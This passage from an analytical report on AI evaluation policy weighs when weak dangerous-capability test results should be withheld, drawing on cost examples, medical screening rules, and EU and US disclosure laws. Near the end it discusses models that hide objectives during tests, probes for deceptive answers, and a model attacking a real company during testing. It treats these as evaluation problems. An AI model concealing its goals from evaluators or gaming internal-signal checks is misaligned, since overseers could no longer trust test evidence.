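| Average cost per model | Safeguards cost 15 | Safeguards cost 11 |
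|---|---|---|
| Release every model unprotected | 10 | 10 |
| Protect every model | 15 | 11 |
| Follow the weak test | 11.65 | 9.61 |
| Follow a test that is right 90% of the time | 3.7 | 2.98 |

A rule that withheld results from every test below a set accuracy would treat the two middle cases alike, because both use the same test. It would prevent a loss of 1.65 in one and forfeit a gain of 0.39 in the other. If half of developers face each price for safeguards, and those who face the price of 11 always use the result well, publication does net harm only when more than about 24% of the others treat the result as pass or fail (0.39 divided by 1.65). The case for withholding therefore depends on how often developers misuse the result and what safeguards cost, as well as on the test's accuracy.

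Keeping safeguards on every model until a validated test clears it would lose 15 units per model in this example, which is worse than misusing the weak test. This precaution is better than releasing every model without safeguards only if a dangerous model would do more than 150 units of harm. A pandemic may well do that much harm, but whoever proposes the precaution should argue that the danger in question would too.

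A better test would help far more than any rule about publication. The test that is right 90% of the time leads to safeguards on 180 of the 1,000 models, at a cost of 2,700 units, and misses 10 dangerous models, which cause 1,000 units of harm. The total is 3.7 units per model, 6.3 less than if tests were ignored altogether. Ending all misuse of the weak test would save only 1.65 units per model. If secrecy stopped outsiders from finding the weak test's faults and so delayed its replacement, it could easily do more harm than the misuse it prevented.

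### How medicine decides

Doctors have long had to decide when a test is worth offering to people who feel well. Wilson and Jungner (1968), in *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, a book for the World Health Organization, set out ten principles, which come to this:

- the disease is an important problem, doctors understand how it develops, and it has an early stage they can recognise;
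- an accepted treatment exists, along with the facilities to diagnose and treat people;
- the test is suitable, and the population finds it acceptable;
- doctors agree on whom to treat;
- the cost of finding cases is in proportion to spending on medical care as a whole;
- finding cases is a continuing process and not a single campaign.

Only two of the ten principles concern the test itself. Most of the others concern the disease and what happens after a result. Similarly, an accurate AI test would be of little use to a developer that had no effective safeguards or had never decided how to respond to a positive result.

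The principles set no minimum accuracy for a suitable test and provide no method for weighing one principle against another, and health authorities that cite them have reached different decisions about the same screening. Health services also apply them before anyone has been tested, when there are no results to withhold, whereas an AI developer usually has the result already. The principles are therefore a better guide to whether testers should keep running a weak test than to whether they should withhold its results.

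The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, dealt with a closer case in their 2018 report *Returning Individual Research Results to Participants*. A researcher who analyses blood samples for a study may learn something about a volunteer's health from a laboratory that does not meet the standards for clinical tests. The Academies' committee recommended that ethics boards let researchers return such results in any of three situations:

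- a laboratory certified for clinical testing produced the result;
- the laboratory follows a quality system with outside oversight, and the study does not intend the result to guide medical decisions;
- the board finds that the result is likely enough to be valuable and unlikely enough to do harm, reviewers independent of the laboratory are confident in the analysis, and participants will learn the limits of the test.

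This scheme combines parts of all three views on AI tests. It makes some validation a condition of release, as supporters of withholding want, but it also requires a statement of limits and sets a lower standard for results that nobody intends to use in treatment. The committee also wanted researchers to plan for the return of results when they design a study, which leaves them less room to base that decision on what they find.

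Medicine's rules can also conflict. American privacy law gives some research participants a right to see results about themselves, while laboratory law forbids uncertified laboratories from reporting results for use in treatment. The committee asked regulators to resolve the contradiction. AI developers could face the same conflict if one government banned the release of unvalidated scores and another required it.

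The analogy is limited. A volunteer has a claim to a result because it is about their own body, and nobody has this claim to an AI model's score. But people whom a dangerous model might harm also have a stake in the decision, and unlike the volunteer, they never agreed to take part.

### Seven proposed conditions

The following list is a synthesis of the cost calculation, the two medical frameworks and the arguments for and against withholding. No law or study proposes it as a whole. An institution would be justified in withholding a weak result from people who would otherwise receive it if:

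1. the result would not change any sound decision;
2. misuse of the result is likely and costly;
3. milder measures, such as a warning or a ban on certain uses, would fail;
4. the institution fixed the rule before it knew the result, and applies it to welcome and unwelcome results alike;
5. the public knows that the institution is withholding a result, and why;
6. an independent body sees the data;
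7. the restriction ends on a set date or when specified new evidence arrives.

A rule that restricts only how a published result may be used should have to meet fewer of these conditions, because it withholds no information. There should still be a reason to expect misuse, and the rule should still be set in advance.

This condition is the hardest to satisfy because whether a result changes any sound decision depends on who reads it. In the example where safeguards cost 15 units, a developer that starts from a 10% probability of danger should ignore the weak test. One that starts from 13%, perhaps because it has seen worrying incidents, should add safeguards after a positive result, which raises the probability to 15.2%. The test can change a sound decision for anyone who starts between about 12.8% and 18%. Three positive results from independent tests of this quality would also raise 10%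 to 16%, so a result that is useless alone may matter when other testers publish theirs. An institution could show that a result is useless for one decision by one kind of reader, but rarely that it is useless to everyone. This favours restricting how the result is used over withholding it. If nobody knows the test's error rates, the institution can only guess whether the result is useless even for that one decision.

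Requiring strong evidence of misuse before restricting results means waiting until people have already made bad decisions, but under a lax standard any tester could claim that the public would misunderstand. A tester could avoid both problems by showing people realistic but invented results in an experiment and comparing the rate of misuse with a break-even figure like the 24% above. Until someone runs such experiments, the institution should at least name the readers it is worried about, the decision they would get wrong and the harm that would follow. When OpenAI withdrew its text classifier, for example, it could have named teachers as the readers and false accusations as the error.

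The requirement to try milder measures first has a practical flaw, because a score published with a warning cannot be withdrawn if readers ignore the warning. Testers would have to use earlier or invented results to learn whether readers heed warnings, and readers may treat a real score for a famous model differently. However, if the fear is that a developer will drop safeguards because of a false pass, a regulator can refuse safety cases that rely on the score, and nobody has to hide it. The case for withholding is stronger when the likely misusers are outside any regulator's reach.

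Fixing a publication rule in advance prevents a company from releasing only the reassuring results. But treating positive and negative results alike can be a mistake when one is much stronger evidence than the other. A positive result on the hard hacking test described earlier multiplies the odds of danger by 20, while a negative result cuts them by a factor of only 1.6, so withholding both would hide strong evidence of danger.

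If the institution instead applied one standard of evidence to both, such as withholding any result that changes the odds by less than a factor of two, it would publish the hard test's positive results and withhold its negative ones. Anyone who knew the test had taken place could then infer a negative result from the silence. Withholding can keep a result secret only when both possible results are too weak to publish, as with the weak test, whose results multiply the odds by 1.2 or 0.8. When a test is informative in only one direction, the institution can only restrict how the results are used, because withholding them would not keep them secret.

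Any rule on withholding scores should exempt incidents that occur during testing, because no rule can anticipate everything a test might reveal. For example, if a model attacks a real company during a low-validity cyber test, the attack matters whatever the test's error rates are.

A public notice that a result exists may mislead readers. If they see that an institute has withheld a biology result, they may assume it was alarming, and a developer could lose customers over a meaningless score. The institute can prevent this by listing every test before running it and posting the same notice whatever the outcome. *Audit Cards* (2025) warns that selective or obscure reporting can make even rigorous tests uninformative, and it suggests what the notice might cover: who carried out the evaluation, its scope and method, the resources the evaluators had access to, the integrity of the process and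 how others reviewed it. The institute could publish all of this while withholding the score.

The independent body may be no better placed than the tester to decide whether to restrict a result. Few people can judge a test of virology or hacking skill, and many of them work for developers or depend on developers for access, as METR does. Government bodies answer to other officials, such as those in Washington who told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. It would help to have one group judge whether the test is weak and another decide whether to release the result, much as the National Academies separated the laboratory review from the ethics board's decision. Either group should be free to say publicly that it disagrees with the restriction, even if it can't reveal the score.

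An end date can make little difference when models improve quickly. The best score on SWE-bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, so a six-month restriction may last for most of the time in which anyone cares about the model. A much shorter restriction would usually end before a validation study was finished, and the institution would have to publish an unvalidated result with its limits stated. That is an acceptable drawback of a firm deadline, because a restriction that lasts until validation could last forever if no validation is possible. A firm deadline also means that withholding under these conditions only delays publication, so it can prevent only early misuse of the result, such as in a decision to release the model.

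None of the earlier cases of withdrawal clearly meets all seven conditions. OpenAI's withdrawal of its text classifier fails the first, because a flag nearly tripled the odds that a machine had written the text and so could have changed a sound decision about which articles to check. Apollo Research's decision not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 comes closer to meeting them all. A pass was almost worthless as evidence, and Apollo explained its decision publicly, but it does not appear to have announced its rule beforehand. Retiring SWE-bench Verified needed much less justification, because OpenAI left the old scores public.

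The following hypothetical case meets every condition. A government institute measures a biology quiz's error rates on control models and finds that neither a high score nor a low one changes the odds that a model is dangerous by more than a fifth. Before testing a new model, the institute announces that it will withhold the score for six weeks, whatever the result, because several developers are about to decide on safeguards and an experiment showed that 40% of comparable decision-makers followed such a score blindly. It gives the data to an outside auditor, and there are no other weak tests that readers could combine with the quiz. Few institutions could show today that a dangerous-capability test meets all these conditions, mainly because they don't know the error rates.

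### What current rules require

Existing rules on AI testing mostly treat disclosure as the default, with exceptions for security and commerce. The rules differ in who receives the results.

| | What the public gets | What an authority gets |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A summary of the risk assessment, where needed to assess or reduce the risks | All relevant test results, with samples |
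| California's SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety frameworks and transparency reports | Incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Summaries of risk assessments and their results; audit results | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Nothing compulsory | Nothing compulsory |

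#### The European Union

The EU has the most detailed requirements on validity. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the AI Act, though they may show compliance in other ways. The Commission expects the chapter to be relevant to only a small number of companies. Enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

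Developers who sign the Code promise that their main tests will have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is accurate within the test, which a developer might show with a large enough sample and checks for leaked questions. For external validity, the Code allows a developer to document how the test differs from the real world, but even a full description of those differences doesn't show that the results apply to a real attack. The Code also exempts simpler tests run during development from these standards.

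To deal with the remaining doubt, the Code sensibly requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for weak elicitation and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. A less reliable test should therefore lead to more caution, although the Code doesn't specify how much.

The Commission's AI Office receives all test results relevant to understanding the risks, descriptions of how testers elicited the model's abilities and scored the results, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Developers may remove material from what they send the Office only if national security law requires it. In the public summary, they may also leave out whatever would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

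Low validity is not a ground for leaving something out, but a developer might argue that an uninformative result is not "relevant" to the risks. The AI Office can then ask for a detailed description of the tests and their results, which developers must keep for at least ten years. It could use this to judge for itself whether the test was as weak as the developer claims.

Under the Code, when outside evaluators study a model after its release, the developer may not delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days (about six weeks), except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. This is a useful precedent for setting an end date on restrictions. Developers must also update their reports when new developments materially undermine the external validity of their tests.

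#### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no standard of validity for the tests, and a summary may leave out details a critic would need.

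In California, developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. As in Europe, a company can't redact a result merely because the test is weak. The duty to explain redactions comes close to the proposed condition that withholding be public, and the EU Code has no equivalent for its public summaries. But California's Office of Emergency Services gets only summaries of risks from internal use, so unlike the EU's AI Office, it cannot check the underlying data.

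SB 53 also in effect restricts how developers use test results, because it bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer might break this rule if it told the public that its model was safe because of a test it knew to be worthless. But the rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, and a developer that has never measured its test's error rates can more easily say that it believed the result. The exemption may therefore discourage developers from finding out how weak their tests are, unless courts decide that relying on an unexamined test is unreasonable.

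New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 let developers redact their safety plans to protect public safety, trade secrets, people's privacy and information that other laws keep confidential. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law. Illinois's SB 315 largely tracks both, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It too requires large developers to include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments in their public reports (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

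Illinois is the first American state to require an independent audit of large developers each year. The law also sets requirements for publishing the audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a check on compliance with the act. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company ran every test in its safety framework without checking whether any of them works. If developers had to state their tests' error rates in the framework, the auditor could check those figures, and the audit would do more to expose weak results.

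#### Technical guidance

The American standards agency NIST asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on a draft called AI 800-2, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises the draft as covering how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. The practices are voluntary, so the draft does not require anyone to publish results and does not need to list what may be redacted.

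Nine national governments and the European Union cooperate on similar guidance through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose earlier name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's *Best Practice* builds on the NIST draft. It tells evaluators to define what they want to measure before choosing a test, to record whether the test measures this directly or only something related, and to inspect the questions by hand where possible. It also advises them to check automated grading against human judgement.

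An evaluator who followed this advice would avoid many of the faults described earlier, such as using a maze puzzle to measure hacking skill. But the guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, which is the stage where a weak score causes harm. It also excludes uplift trials and tests of safeguards, and leaves most of the detail on testing AI agents to other documents, although these three kinds of test provide some of the most useful evidence about dangerous capabilities.

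### Claims that tests cannot support

Even a developer that followed all these rules might not be able to prove what regulators want to know. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks from around the world. They conclude that governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape human control and has only limited power to cause a catastrophe. But testers mostly supply evidence of how the model behaves during tests.

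Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability or that its bias stays within a limit, but not that they can prove a model has no hidden objective. A model that hides its objective during the test produces the same results as a model without one. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 for a similar reason.

They use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access needed to produce the evidence a rule relies on and the access independent testers have. Their scale of access runs from seeing only a model's outputs, through reading the developer's documents, to inspecting the model's internal workings. They judge that special access arrangements could close the gap for the AI Act's duties on advanced models, but that the access needed for SB 53 isn't widely available.

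The rating of SB 53 is open to question. The law requires companies to summarise their own assessments and not to mislead the public, which a company can do without proving that its model lacks hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company can comply with a law even if nobody can verify the claims underlying it, and that their ratings depend partly on judgement. They checked only four of the 21 texts against the original wording, but those four included SB 53 and the relevant part of the AI Act.

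Seth and Sankarapu's argument still matters for the choice between withholding and publishing. When a law requires a developer to explain why a risk is acceptable, and no available test can show whether it is, the developer is likely to cite a weak result because it has nothing better. Withholding such results from the public would not remove the requirement, and developers would keep citing them to regulators in private. Seth and Sankarapu instead want legal texts to state how much behavioural tests can establish and to set different standards of proof for different claims, which would make restrictions on the use of results part of the law.

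They also want testers to examine a model's internal activity, for example with a simple statistical tool called a linear probe. In research they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of a model's deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. A flag from such a probe multiplies the odds of deception by at least 95, compared with 1.2 for a positive result on the weak test. But if only one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, about 91% of the flags would still be false. The researchers could measure these error rates because they knew which answers were deceptive. Nobody knows whether the rates would hold for a model that had learned to deceive without its developers' knowledge.

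Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial of this kind of evidence. A developer would claim, for example, that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons, and supply evidence from inside the model. An independent verifier would try to reproduce that evidence on secure hardware and publish its verdict even if it could not. Minimum standards would be set beforehand, outside the contract between developer and verifier. The trial would meet two of the proposed conditions, a rule fixed in advance and equal treatment of good and bad results, without withholding the outcome from anyone.

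Seth and Sankarapu think the simpler parts of the trial are currently feasible only for models much smaller than the leading ones. A developer might also train a model to produce the right internal signals without making it any safer. If the trial shows that such evidence can't be made reliable, Seth and Sankarapu would rather have governments narrow the claims they ask developers to prove than accept weaker evidence for the same claims.
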